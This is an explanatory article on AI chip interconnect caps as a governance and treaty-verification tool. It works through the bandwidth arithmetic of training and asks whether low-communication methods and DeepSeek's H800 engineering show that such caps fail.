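# Can low-communication training defeat limits on AI chip interconnects?

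## What is an interconnect cap, and why might it stop large training runs?

An interconnect cap is a limit on how fast AI chips can exchange data over the links between them, which are called the interconnect. Engineers measure this speed in bits or bytes per second (a byte is eight bits). A government could impose a cap by law, a treaty could require one, or a manufacturer could build one into the hardware. Caps attract interest because training a large model requires much more communication between chips than running a finished one. Developers train the largest AI models on thousands of chips that exchange data constantly, while a finished model can answer its users on a much smaller group of chips that sends very little data to other groups. A government might therefore slow the links and leave the chips running. The chips would still be useful for running existing models but nearly useless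 for training a large new one.

### Why training takes thousands of chips

A large language model is a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, which developers adjust until the model predicts text well. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion of them. A single chip doesn't have enough memory to train it. At 16 bits per number, the weights take up about 810 gigabytes (GB), and NVIDIA's H100, the field's usual reference chip, holds 80 GB. Training needs even more memory because the chips must also store the adjustments they compute.

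The bigger reason is the amount of arithmetic, which is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. *Article V Chip Consolidation*, a set of notes on a draft treaty against superintelligence from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, estimates that 16 H100s running at half their peak speed would need two years to perform 10^24 FLOP. At that pace, a run of 10^26 FLOP would need nearly 12,000 H100s for a hundred days. Meta used about 16,000 for much of Llama's training.

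A training run is a long series of steps. Each step starts with a forward pass, in which the chips run a batch of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), through the model's layers to get predictions. In the backward pass, they go through the layers in reverse and calculate how a small change to each weight would affect the error. The results are called gradients. The chips use them to adjust all the weights, and the next step starts from the new values. Based on the figures used in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a step for Llama covered 16 million tokens and took about 6.2 seconds.

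In ordinary training, each chip needs the new weights before it can start the next step, and those weights depend on the results every other chip computes from its share of the batch. A slow link therefore leaves expensive chips idle and lowers utilization, the fraction of each chip's peak speed that goes into useful training.

### The two networks in a data center

Chips in a data center exchange data over two networks, one much faster than the other. The faster one, the scale-up network, joins the chips within one server or rack. NVIDIA's newest rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, holds 72 chips, and NVIDIA lists its scale-up links (NVLink) at 3 terabytes per second (TB/s) per chip. The scale-out network joins servers and racks using InfiniBand or Ethernet equipment. On the same rack, it provides 0.45 TB/s per chip, counting both directions, which is about a seventh as much. That is still more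 than a thousand times the speed of a gigabit home connection.

### What the chips send one another

Developers divide a model and its training among chips in four main ways, which differ greatly in how much data the chips exchange and how often.

In data parallelism, developers make several full copies of the model, called replicas, and train each on different text. A replica may occupy one chip or many. After every step, the replicas must combine their gradients, or they would become different models. They use an all-reduce, which combines numbers held by many chips and gives every chip the result. A full set of gradients is as large as the model, so at 16 bits per number, each Llama replica would send about 810 GB and receive the same amount every 6.2 seconds. Each of the 128 chips that held a replica would send and receive a little over 6 GB.

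Tensor parallelism splits the calculations inside each layer across chips. Each chip then holds only a partial result, and the chips have to add these results together before the next layer can begin. They exchange activations, the intermediate results that one layer passes to the next, which in Llama are 16,384 numbers for every token. *Scaling Inference Prefill with High Radix Photonic Interconnects* (Madhavan, 2026) counts an all-reduce, the operation that adds the partial results together, at every layer. Llama has 126 layers, and each training step goes through them forward and backward, so a step requires hundreds of exchanges. For this reason, developers usually keep tensor parallelism within a single server.

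Pipeline parallelism places successive layers on different chips. Each chip runs its layers and passes the activations to the next, and in the backward pass gradients of the same size return along the chain. For Llama, this traffic is about 33 kilobytes (KB) per token in each direction across each boundary between chips. A replica that handles 131,072 tokens in a step, as Llama's replicas did, sends about 4.3 GB forward across each boundary and the same amount back. This is far less than 810 GB of gradients, which makes pipeline parallelism worth considering for training over slow links.

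Expert parallelism places the experts of a mixture-of-experts model on different chips. Experts are subnetworks, and each token uses only a few of them. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for each token. At every mixture-of-experts layer, each token's activations travel to the chips that hold its experts, and the results travel back, in both the forward and backward passes. According to NVIDIA, which sells chip interconnects, developers of frontier models have converged on this design, and communication increasingly determines how well their training scales.

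A large run combines several of these methods and splits their traffic between the two networks. Tensor and expert traffic recurs at every layer, so it stays on the scale-up network. Gradients are sent once a step and can cross the scale-out network while the chips keep calculating. When NVIDIA's engineers expanded a DeepSeek-V3 training test from 256 chips to 1,024, on the generation of racks before Vera Rubin, each chip kept 98.5% of its speed, so the gradient traffic added almost no time. A mild cap on the scale-out network would therefore probably do little to slow training, and a cap meant to stop it has to be severe.

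### Slowing chips instead of destroying them

Proposals for such severe caps come mostly from people who want an international agreement to halt or slow AI development. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers expect superhuman AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods, has drafted such an agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The draft would ban training any new model with more than 10^24 FLOP but let people keep using existing models.

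An agreement like this leaves a very large stock of chips that their owners may no longer use for their most demanding purpose. The parties could destroy the surplus, which is easy to verify and hard to reverse, but this would also give up the chips' other uses, from scientific work to ordinary business. Or they could keep the chips and monitor them. The treaty notes from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* favor gathering nearly all AI chips into monitored facilities, where they could run old models. The notes describe this as the only feasible option at present short of destroying the chips, because current chips have weak security features.

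Inspectors would then need to check that chips supposed to be serving an old model are not training a new one. They would have to do this without reading the owner's code or data, which neither the United States nor China is likely to hand over. A cap on the links between groups of chips offers a way, because training requires groups to exchange much more data than serving does. Groups that train a model together have to combine gradients for every weight, while a group that serves a model only takes in and puts out text and doesn't need to exchange anything with other groups serving the same model.

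Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate that ordinary data-parallel training of DeepSeek-R1, a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, would move on the order of 10^11 bytes per second in and out of each replica. A rack of 72 chips serving the model would need about 10^6 bytes per second. They also measured traffic on a toy cluster of two servers with two older chips each, and found about 1 GB per second between the servers during training and about 10 KB per second during serving. Both ratios are around 100,000. The close match is partly luck, since the estimate is loose and the test cluster had only four chips. But the estimate could be wrong by a factor of a hundred and still leave plenty of room for a cap between serving and training traffic.

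A cap in that range would make a large run slow, but not impossible. Scher and Thiergart aim to make a run take about 100 times longer than it would on the same chips with normal links. They reason that few governments would cheat on a treaty for a model that arrives decades late.

### Chip-level caps and boundary caps

The phrase "interconnect limit" covers two arrangements that have little in common beyond the name.

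A chip-level cap slows each chip's links to its neighbors. Suppose NVIDIA sold its 72-chip rack with every chip's NVLink cut from 3 TB/s to 1 TB/s. Each tensor-parallel and expert-parallel exchange inside the rack would take about three times as long, while the cables to other racks would carry as much as before. NVIDIA capped the H800 this way to sell it in China under US export rules. Future chips might enforce a cap more flexibly. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that meter their own NVLink traffic and throttle themselves unless they hold a valid digital license. The H100 already has counters that track NVLink traffic, but they were designed for debugging, and firmware can access them. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) considers them the weakest basis for a control that a determined owner would try to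 defeat.

A boundary cap slows data entering or leaving a group of chips but leaves the links within the group alone, which makes the group an island. Scher and Thiergart sketch an island of 128 H100s with internal links of 400 gigabits per second or more and an outside connection of 1 megabit per second, about 400,000 times less. They would use network equipment with a physical switch between slow and fast settings, and inspectors would check the switch's position with security cameras and occasional visits. Data centers could retrofit this to chips they already own. An earlier proposal, the Fixed Set, would have manufacturers build the chips into such groups from the start.

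MIRI's draft agreement also contains a bandwidth threshold, which helps determine which chips inspectors must monitor and is not a boundary cap. Scher and colleagues count chips in separate servers as a single cluster if the links between the servers add up to more than 25 gigabits per second. This threshold is 25,000 times looser than the 1-megabit limit and would not prevent much by itself.

A boundary cap is better than a chip-level cap at keeping surplus chips useful. Training and serving large models both require heavy traffic among dozens or even hundreds of chips, so a chip-level cap slows both, and their owner loses some of the value that the policy was supposed to preserve. A boundary cap doesn't slow serving, but it also doesn't slow training runs small enough to fit inside one island, and islands are becoming powerful. At half its listed peak speed for 8-bit training, a single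 Vera Rubin rack would perform 10^24 FLOP, the most that MIRI's draft allows, in about 18 days. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take the same rack about five years. At best, a boundary cap can prevent many islands from being joined into one large run, and other rules would have to deal with what happens inside each island.

The distinction also determines which evidence is relevant. Under a chip-level cap, a developer has to send tensor and expert traffic, which recurs at every layer, through narrower links, so the question is how well anyone has trained on chips like the H800. A boundary cap leaves that traffic unrestricted within each island, but replicas on separate islands have to stay in agreement while barely exchanging gradients. The relevant experiments are those with groups of chips that communicate rarely or in heavily compressed form. Training a good model on chips with slow NVLink but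 a normal scale-out network doesn't show how training would go with 1 megabit per second between islands.

The case for either cap assumes that training needs constant heavy traffic, an assumption now in doubt, particularly for boundary caps. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, report that newer training methods often reduce synchronization among replicas by as much as a factor of 500. The best-known method, DiLoCo, lets each replica train alone for hundreds of steps before it exchanges anything with the others.

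## How much bandwidth does training need, and when does a cap begin to slow it?

How far a method like DiLoCo weakens a cap depends on how much bandwidth ordinary training needs. A short calculation gives this amount for data parallelism, which matters most under a boundary cap.

### The requirement for data parallelism

The all-reduce at each training step usually has two halves. In the first, each replica collects a different share of the gradients from all the others and adds it up. In the second, it sends the sum back to them. Each replica sends almost a full set of gradients in each half, so for a model with P parameters and b bytes per gradient, it sends about 2Pb bytes per step and receives the same amount.

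Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, prove that replicas cannot get below this figure if they add the numbers themselves and each message holds a single partial sum. Network switches that add the numbers in transit can roughly halve it. The 810 GB given above for Llama counts one set of gradients, so in an ordinary all-reduce each of its 128 replicas would send about 1.6 TB.

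The time available for sending depends on the arithmetic. Each token costs about 6 FLOP per parameter: a multiplication and an addition in the forward pass, and twice as much work in the backward pass. If a replica handles T tokens per step and its chips together perform C useful FLOP per second, a step takes 6PT/C seconds. To send everything in that time, the replica needs

bandwidth ≥ 2Pb ÷ (6PT/C) = bC/(3T)

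The number of parameters cancels out. A larger model has more gradients to send, but its steps last longer in the same proportion.

Suppose a replica has 64 chips, each performing 4×10^14 useful FLOP per second, which is about 40% of an H100's peak for 16-bit numbers. If it handles 65,536 tokens per step and sends 2-byte gradients, it needs about 260 GB/s in each direction, or 4 GB/s per chip. This rate is the same whether the replica trains a model of Llama's size, sending 1.6 TB every 6.2 seconds, or an 8-billion-parameter model, sending 32 GB every 0.12 seconds.

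The cancellation does not hold for a mixture-of-experts model. Each token uses only some of the parameters, which reduces the computation, but the replicas still have to exchange gradients for all of them. The required bandwidth therefore rises by the ratio of total to active parameters. For DeepSeek-V3 the ratio is about 18, so the replica in the example would need 4.7 TB/s. DeepSeek's newer V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion per token, a ratio of 33. The shift to sparser models has made gradient traffic a bigger obstacle than it was for Llama.

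### When a cap starts to cost something

The backward pass computes gradients one layer at a time, so chips can send each layer's gradients while they compute the rest, which is called overlap. With perfect overlap, a step takes as long as the computation or the communication, whichever is longer. A bandwidth cap therefore does not slow training until communication takes longer than computation. Beyond that point, halving the bandwidth doubles the length of a step.

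Training can never fully overlap communication with computation. Gradients don't exist until the backward pass begins, so Austin, Douglas and colleagues at Google DeepMind compare gradient traffic with the backward pass alone in *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* (2025). The backward pass is about two-thirds of the computation, so on this stricter test the example needs about 390 GB/s instead of 260. The gradients of the model's first layer also appear last, when no backward computation is left to overlap with sending them.

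Even so, data centers have a lot of spare bandwidth for dense models. NVIDIA gives each chip in its GB300 racks 800 gigabits per second of scale-out bandwidth, or 100 GB/s, and reports 1,648 trillion FLOP per second per chip when training DeepSeek-V3. At that speed, with 65,536 tokens per replica, a dense model would need about 17 GB/s per chip, so a cap could remove about five-sixths of the bandwidth before it slowed the run. A model as sparse as DeepSeek-V3, with the same number of tokens per replica, would need about 300 GB/s per chip. That is three times what the network provides, so the developer would have to give each replica more tokens.

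Engineers at Meta, which trains models across several buildings, measured this difference in *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026). They throttled the links between groups of H100s to as little as a sixteenth of full bandwidth. When gradients crossed the slow links, a dense 17-billion-parameter model took at most about a quarter longer per step. That run had about 360,000 tokens per replica, so by the formula it needed less than 1 GB/s per chip. A mixture-of-experts model slowed much more, because its gradient traffic grew in proportion to the number of experts. With 128 experts and the tightest throttle, sending pipeline traffic over the slow links instead of gradients sped up training by 49%, since pipeline traffic doesn't grow with the number of experts.

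Once a cap passes the threshold, training slows sharply. The table shows the effect of different caps on the 64-chip replica from the example, assuming it trains a dense model of Llama's size and overlaps communication perfectly with computation.

| Cap on the replica, in each direction | Time per step | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| 260 GB/s or more | 6.2 seconds | none |
| 26 GB/s | 62 seconds | 10 times |
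| 1 GB/s | 27 minutes | 260 times |
| 1 gigabit per second | 3.6 hours | 2,100 times |
| 1 megabit per second | 150 days | 2.1 million times |

Adding chips doesn't speed up a run that has hit a boundary cap. Each step lasts as long as it takes to send 2Pb bytes through the island's outside link, and neither a bigger island nor more islands shortens that time. More chips do help when each has its own link to the network. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that utilization in such a cluster falls only with about the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips, so total speed keeps rising as chips are added. A developer can then make up for slow links by buying more chips, though a growing share of the cluster's capacity is wasted.

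Data movement will eventually slow training in normal data centers too. With H100-class hardware and ordinary links, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect it to start lowering utilization when a three-month run exceeds about 10^28 FLOP. Their estimate is rough, since small changes in the assumptions move it by a factor of ten or more.

### Sending less

A developer under a cap can change two more terms. If replicas train alone for H steps between exchanges, they send 2Pb bytes once every H steps instead of every step. If they also compress what they send by a factor c, each exchange shrinks by that factor. The average requirement becomes

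bandwidth ≥ bC/(3THc)

With H = 500 and c = 10, the example's 260 GB/s falls to 52 MB/s, or about 420 megabits per second. A cap of 1 gigabit per second, which would slow ordinary training by a factor of 2,100, would not slow this run at all. A cap of 1 megabit per second would still slow it by a factor of about 420. Both methods can also make the model worse, which limits how large H and c can usefully be.

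Actual savings can be smaller than the formula predicts. When Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried DiLoCo on their four-chip cluster with an exchange every 500 steps, traffic between the servers fell roughly 100-fold, from over 10 TB to about 100 GB. The short length of the test may explain much of the gap.

### Why not just use larger batches?

Developers can't give each replica 500 times as many tokens per step, because batches stop being useful beyond a certain size. Under the formula, that increase would save as much bandwidth as setting H to 500, without any new training method.

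A gradient from one batch is a noisy estimate of the gradient over all the training text. When batches are small, doubling their size improves the estimate enough that the run needs about half as many steps. Once the estimate is precise, extra tokens barely improve it, and most of the added computation is wasted. The batch size where this begins, summed over all replicas, is called the critical batch size.

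For a given batch size and overall training speed, splitting a run across more islands does not reduce the bandwidth each replica needs. Each replica gets fewer tokens when more of them share the batch. Substituting that into the formula gives a requirement per replica of b times the speed of the whole run, divided by three times the number of tokens in the whole batch, regardless of the number of replicas. To finish a dense run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days with batches of 36 million tokens, each replica needs about 210 GB/s, whether there are ten replicas or a thousand. Taking 1,000 days would reduce this to 21 GB/s.

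*How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (Schaipp, 2026) discusses a formula from McCandlish and colleagues (2018) that estimates the tradeoff between steps and tokens. At the critical batch size, a run needs twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of tokens. At ten times that size, it needs 1.1 times the minimum steps but 11 times the minimum tokens. The larger batch therefore reduces total gradient traffic by 45% but multiplies computation by 5.5. Under a tight boundary cap, it could cut training time by at most 45%. The formula is only an approximation. Schaipp points out that it implies the best batch size is one, which is wrong for the optimizer most developers use.

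Several estimates put the critical batch size for large runs in the tens of millions of tokens:

- *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a law from Zhang and colleagues, 22.91 × D^0.47, where D is the number of training tokens. For 15 trillion tokens, about what Meta used for Llama 3, this gives 36 million.
- Schaipp's own fit gives a best batch of about 19 million tokens for the same amount of text. Batches that waste no more than 5% of the computation span a range of about a factor of four.
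- Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured it directly. They took partly trained models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, continued training each at several batch sizes, and looked for the largest batch that did no harm. The limit started near zero, rose quickly and leveled off at about 17 million tokens for both models.

The first two figures extrapolate laws from much smaller runs, so they could easily be off by a factor of two or more. But Llama's batch was already 16 million tokens, which leaves little room. All three works also find that model size hardly affects the limit, so a larger model doesn't by itself permit larger batches. Training on more text does, but by Zhang's law, ten times as much text raises the limit only about threefold.

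Better optimizers, the rules that turn gradients into weight changes, have raised the limit on batch size somewhat. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) compared the standard optimizer, AdamW, with Muon and SOAP, two newer ones that treat each matrix of weights as a unit instead of adjusting every weight separately. Muon and SOAP kept training well with batches of up to 100 million tokens, while AdamW got worse. DeepSeek already uses Muon for most of V4. Mixtures of experts may also tolerate larger batches, since each expert processes only a small part of the batch (1/32 if each token uses 8 of 256 experts). But the parts of the model that all tokens share still process the whole batch, and nobody seems to have settled how much sparsity helps overall.

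Increasing the batch size from 25 million to 100 million tokens cuts the required bandwidth to a quarter, which might be enough to get a developer around a mild cap. If the cap is thousands of times below the requirement, larger batches alone barely help, and the developer has to rely on local steps and compression.

### Traffic that recurs at every layer

Chip-level caps restrict different traffic, so the bandwidth calculation changes. Suppose N chips use tensor parallelism to train a model of hidden width h (the number of activations that represent one token between layers), and each chip performs F useful FLOP per second.

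Each layer typically needs four all-reduces, two in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. At 2 bytes per activation, each chip sends 16h(N−1)/N bytes per token. A standard layer has about 12h² parameters, which is very close to Llama's average, so it requires 72h² FLOP per token, shared among the N chips. Dividing the traffic by the time gives

bandwidth per chip ≈ 0.22F(N−1)/h

in each direction. For Llama's width of 16,384, eight chips and the same chip speed as before, this is about 38 GB/s per chip, more than nine times what data parallelism needed in the 64-chip example.

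Here, traffic and computation both grow in proportion to the number of tokens, so larger batches don't help. Local steps don't help either, because the chips that share a layer must exchange activations even when their replica is training independently of the others. To reduce traffic relative to computation, a developer can split each layer across fewer chips or use a wider model. Austin and colleagues find that on Google's TPU v5p chips, most models can be split this way across only 8 to 16 chips before communication takes longer than computation.

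Overlapping communication with computation is also harder. Unless engineers find other work for the chips while they wait for each sum, the transfer time adds directly to the step. With 380 GB/s links and no overlap, the traffic in the example would make each step 10% longer, and halving the link speed would raise that to 20%. Any reduction in bandwidth from a chip-level cap can therefore slow training, although the slowdown stays small while the links are much faster than the required 38 GB/s.

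The requirement also grows with chip speed. A chip as fast as those in NVIDIA's DeepSeek-V3 test would need nearly 160 GB/s in the same arrangement, if it still sent 2-byte activations. A cap fixed in bytes per second therefore becomes stricter as chips get faster.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives a similar rule for expert parallelism. Communication can happen entirely during computation if the chip's speed divided by its bandwidth is no higher than the number of FLOP the work requires per byte sent. In V4-Pro, sending a token to one expert and returning the result takes 3 bytes per activation, and the expert performs 6,144 FLOP per byte. So 1 GB/s of bandwidth is enough for about 6.1 trillion FLOP per second, and a chip performing 4×10^14 FLOP per second would need about 65 GB/s.

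Reaching this threshold in practice takes careful scheduling, so that some experts compute while tokens for others are still in transit. The engineers found that faster links bring little benefit above the threshold, and they advise chip makers not to add bandwidth unconditionally. By the same reasoning, a chip-level cap would do little to slow V4-Pro if it left the bandwidth for expert traffic above the threshold.

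## What does DeepSeek's training on H800 chips show about interconnect caps?

The United States tried a chip-level cap for about a year from October 2022. Companies could sell powerful AI chips to China without a license if the chips had slow enough links, and NVIDIA designed the H800 to qualify. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, then used 2,048 H800s to train DeepSeek-V3, which matched leading American models of 2024, such as GPT-4o, on many benchmarks. This run is good evidence that a mild chip-level cap fails, weak evidence about a severe one, and almost no evidence about boundary caps, though people often cite it as proof that interconnect limits don't work.

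### The 600 GB/s threshold

The cap came from *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a rule issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports. The rule required a license to send a chip to China only if the chip met two conditions. Its connections to other chips, excluding ordinary memory, had to carry at least 600 GB/s, counting both directions, and its computing score had to be at least 4,800. The score is the number of trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, so a chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit FLOP per second scores exactly 4,800. The bureau planned to deny most applications, so needing a license was close to a ban.

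NVIDIA's A100, the standard AI chip of the time, barely met both conditions, with a score of 4,992 and links of exactly 600 GB/s. A chip that missed either condition wasn't covered by the rule, so NVIDIA kept the computing speed and slowed the links. By November 2022 it was offering the A800, an A100 with 400 GB/s of NVLink. In 2023 it slowed the links of the newer H100 in the same way and sold the result as the H800. The rule also covered chips that were "programmable to have" the higher speed, so NVIDIA had to slow the links in a way that buyers couldn't reverse by changing a software setting.

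*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek engineers who used the chips, lists link bandwidth of 400 GB/s for the H800 and 900 GB/s for the H100. Early press reports had put the H800's figure near 300 GB/s. The 400 GB/s counts both directions, so each H800 can send its neighbors 200 GB/s, of which DeepSeek got about 160 GB/s in practice. NVIDIA also reduced the chip's 64-bit arithmetic performance, which matters for scientific simulation but not for training language models.

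| Chip | 16-bit FLOP per second | NVLink, both directions |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 trillion | 600 GB/s |
| A800 | 312 trillion | 400 GB/s |
| H100 | 989 trillion | 900 GB/s |
| H800 | 989 trillion | 400 GB/s |
| H20 | 148 trillion | 900 GB/s |
| H200 | 989 trillion | 900 GB/s |

### Why the bureau dropped it

In October 2023 the bureau removed the interconnect condition. In a press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security attributed the change to public comments, recent technology and its own analysis of how the first rule had affected national security. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the rule that made the change, adds a more specific reason. The bureau had learned that some chips outside the first rule offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to those it had restricted. (The document is inconsistent on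 this point. In a reply to one commenter, the bureau wrote that it was keeping the transfer-rate condition. But the new thresholds don't include one, and the press release states outright that the bureau removed it.)

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, 14 months after the bureau gave up on slow links as a way to hinder training.

Since then, the general thresholds have depended on computing performance. A data-center chip that scores 4,800 or more needs a license however slow its links are, and the H800 scores about 15,800. A second measure, performance density, relates the score to the chip's area, which stops buyers from getting around the rule with many smaller chips.

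NVIDIA's next chip for China, the H20, reversed the H800's design. It had the full 900 GB/s of NVLink but only about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed. Its score of 2,368 was just under the new rule's threshold of 2,400 for a chip of its density. A developer would need almost seven H20s to match the arithmetic speed of one H800. Serving a model depends more on memory and links than training does, so the H20 was arguably closer than the H800 to a chip that serves well and trains badly.

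In April 2025, the US government again used interconnect speed as a criterion for export controls, in an order to a single company. NVIDIA disclosed that the government now required a license for the H20 and for any chip that matched its memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. A few months later, the government began to grant licenses for the H20.

The Bureau of Industry and Security loosened the policy further in January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). It now considers exports to China case by case if a chip scores below 21,000 and has less than 6,500 GB/s of memory bandwidth. The H200, an H100 with more and faster memory, qualifies. The thresholds for this review don't limit interconnect bandwidth, though applicants have to report it and an independent American laboratory has to confirm the figure.

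The bureau issued another rule in November 2026. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, mainly describes changes to the controls on Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centers and on exports to countries where smuggling is a concern. The United States thus seems to have moved from limiting chips' interconnects to limiting their processing power, their memory and who may use them.

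### How DeepSeek trained around the slow links

DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3×10^24 FLOP, more than three times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. The cluster had 256 servers with eight H800s each, and every chip had its own 400-gigabit InfiniBand adapter for sending data to other servers at 50 GB/s. The links between chips in the same server were only three or four times as fast as the links between servers, compared with nine times as fast for H100 servers with the same adapters.

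This changed which kinds of parallelism made sense. Zhao and colleagues write that DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism in training, even inside a server, because the H800's limited NVLink bandwidth made it inefficient. The earlier formula for tensor-parallel traffic supports this. For a model of V3's width, split across eight chips each running at 4×10^14 FLOP per second, each chip would need about 86 GB/s. With 160 GB/s available, that traffic would have made each step more than 50% longer if communication did not overlap with computation.

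Without tensor parallelism, each chip had to hold the attention weights and activations for whole layers, so memory became the next problem. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the engineers stored many activations in 8 bits, kept some of the optimizer's records in 16 bits instead of 32, and recomputed intermediate results that took little compute instead of saving them. They also moved a running average of the weights to the servers' ordinary memory.

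They then used pipeline parallelism to split the layers into 16 stages, and expert parallelism to spread the experts in each layer over 64 chips in eight servers. Each of V3's mixture-of-experts layers has 256 of these experts, so each chip held four per layer. One replica of the model therefore took up 1,024 chips (16 stages of 64), or half the cluster. The two replicas shared their gradients at every step, as in ordinary training.

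This arrangement put heavy traffic on InfiniBand. Each token uses eight of the 256 experts, and if they sat in eight different servers, the chip would have to send the token over the slower network eight times at every layer. DeepSeek reduced this traffic with node-limited routing (a node is a server):

1. The engineers put 32 of a layer's experts in each of the eight servers.
2. For each token, the model rates how well every expert suits it. The software adds up the two best ratings in each server and picks the four servers with the highest totals.
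3. The token's eight experts must come from those four servers.
4. The chip sends the token over InfiniBand once per server, however many of its experts are there. Inside the server, NVLink carries copies to the right chips.

At worst, a token now crosses InfiniBand four times instead of eight. But this also restricts the model, because a token can't be sent to an expert in a fifth server even if that expert suits it better. Zhao and colleagues report that DeepSeek checked each of its techniques on smaller models first, but they give no separate figure for this restriction's effect on quality.

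The engineers also reduced the traffic by sending tokens to the experts at 8 bits per activation instead of 16. They returned the experts' results at 16 bits because they judged that this step needed the precision. Together the two steps took 3 bytes per activation instead of 4.

DeepSeek says that even after these changes, expert traffic took about as long as computation, so a chip that did one and then the other would have spent around half its time waiting. DualPipe, the company's pipeline schedule, reduces this wait by overlapping the two. It pairs the forward pass of one small batch with the backward pass of another and splits each into attention, sending tokens to experts, running the experts' calculations, and collecting the results. While tokens from one batch are in transit, the chip computes for the other. DeepSeek reports that this can completely hide both expert and pipeline traffic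 behind computation.

DualPipe also reduces the idle periods, called bubbles, that occur in every pipeline. At the start of a step, the later stages wait for the first batch to reach them, and at the end the early stages run out of work. DualPipe feeds batches into the pipeline from both ends at once, so the chips at each end start immediately. In the measurements that Zhao and colleagues published, the chips spent about 14 seconds of a 19.9-second step running paired forward and backward passes and lost about 2 seconds to bubbles.

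### What the workaround cost

DeepSeek assigned 20 of each H800's 132 streaming multiprocessors (SMs), the units that do the chip's calculations, to moving data between the two networks. If that 15% all counts as lost computing capacity, the 2,048 chips did the work of about 1,740. But the slow NVLink didn't cause all of this loss, because an H100 cluster that sent expert traffic over InfiniBand in the same way would also have needed SMs to handle it.

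DualPipe also uses more memory. Batches enter the pipeline from both ends, so each chip has to hold layers from two different parts of the model, and the pipeline as a whole holds two copies of the parameters. DeepSeek considers the increase small because it spread the experts over so many chips.

The engineering effort is harder to measure. DeepSeek wrote its own training framework and its own communication software, parts of which used PTX, a low-level language for NVIDIA chips that most developers never work with. It also designed the routing, software and network to fit one another. Few companies could have done this in 2024. It takes less effort now because DeepSeek has published the designs and released much of the code. A cap that works by making training difficult to engineer becomes less effective once somebody publishes a solution.

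Even so, the run was efficient. The table compares it with Meta's training of Llama 3.1 405B on H100s, estimating compute for both at 6 FLOP per active parameter per token.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 2,048 H800s | about 16,000 H100s |
| Training compute | 3.3×10^24 FLOP | 3.8×10^25 FLOP |
| Chip-hours | 2.66 million | 30.8 million |
| Useful FLOP per second per chip, during steps | 340 trillion | 400 trillion |
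| Share of 16-bit peak | 35% | 41% |
| Main number format | 8-bit | 16-bit |

Zhao and colleagues report a higher utilization for V3, 38.9% or 43.7%, because they include the arithmetic of attention, which the simple count leaves out. The 43.7% figure also includes attention calculations that the model doesn't need. By any of these measures, utilization on the H800s is close to that on the H100s.

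That result is less impressive than it looks because DeepSeek measured utilization against the chips' 16-bit peak but did most of its large calculations in 8-bit arithmetic, which the chips can do twice as fast. Against the 8-bit peak, its utilization was about half as high. Even with 8-bit arithmetic, DeepSeek got slightly less work out of each chip than Meta got with 16-bit.

Comparing the chip-hours also requires care. DeepSeek's total is exactly its stated 180,000 hours per trillion tokens multiplied by 14.8 trillion tokens, so it seems to have been calculated from the normal training speed, without interruptions. Meta's total probably includes some lost time. DeepSeek also excludes earlier research and failed experiments from its total and from its well-known cost of $5.6 million, which assumes a rent of $2 per chip-hour.

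We can't tell from these runs how much of the gap came from the slow NVLink, because V3 and Llama differ in design, and models with many small experts are hard to run efficiently on any chip. Eight-bit training also added overhead on this generation of hardware, since the chips had to keep moving partial sums out of their fastest units to preserve accuracy. A fair test would train V3 on H100s with software written for them, but DeepSeek published no such run.

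NVIDIA's test of the same model on its GB300 racks is the nearest substitute. Each GB300 chip trained the model about four times as fast as one of DeepSeek's H800s, although its peak 8-bit speed is only about two and a half times as high. Faster links probably account for some of the difference, since NVLink joins 72 chips in each rack, compared with eight in each of DeepSeek's servers. But NVIDIA's chips also had more memory and better support for 8-bit training, and NVIDIA could draw on more than a year of other people's work on the model.

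### Did the cap fail, or was it too mild to test?

The cap failed if its purpose was to stop Chinese companies from training strong models. DeepSeek trained one in less than two months, at a speed per chip not far below Meta's. The bureau had reached much the same judgment about the chips a year earlier. Within weeks of the government publishing the limit, the manufacturer had a chip just below it that kept nearly everything customers wanted, and this could easily happen again.

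But the H800's restrictions were much lighter than the interconnect caps that advocates now propose. NVIDIA cut the bandwidth of one of the chip's two networks by a factor of 2.25 and left its arithmetic speed unchanged. Scher and Thiergart want to cut the bandwidth between groups of chips by a factor of hundreds of thousands.

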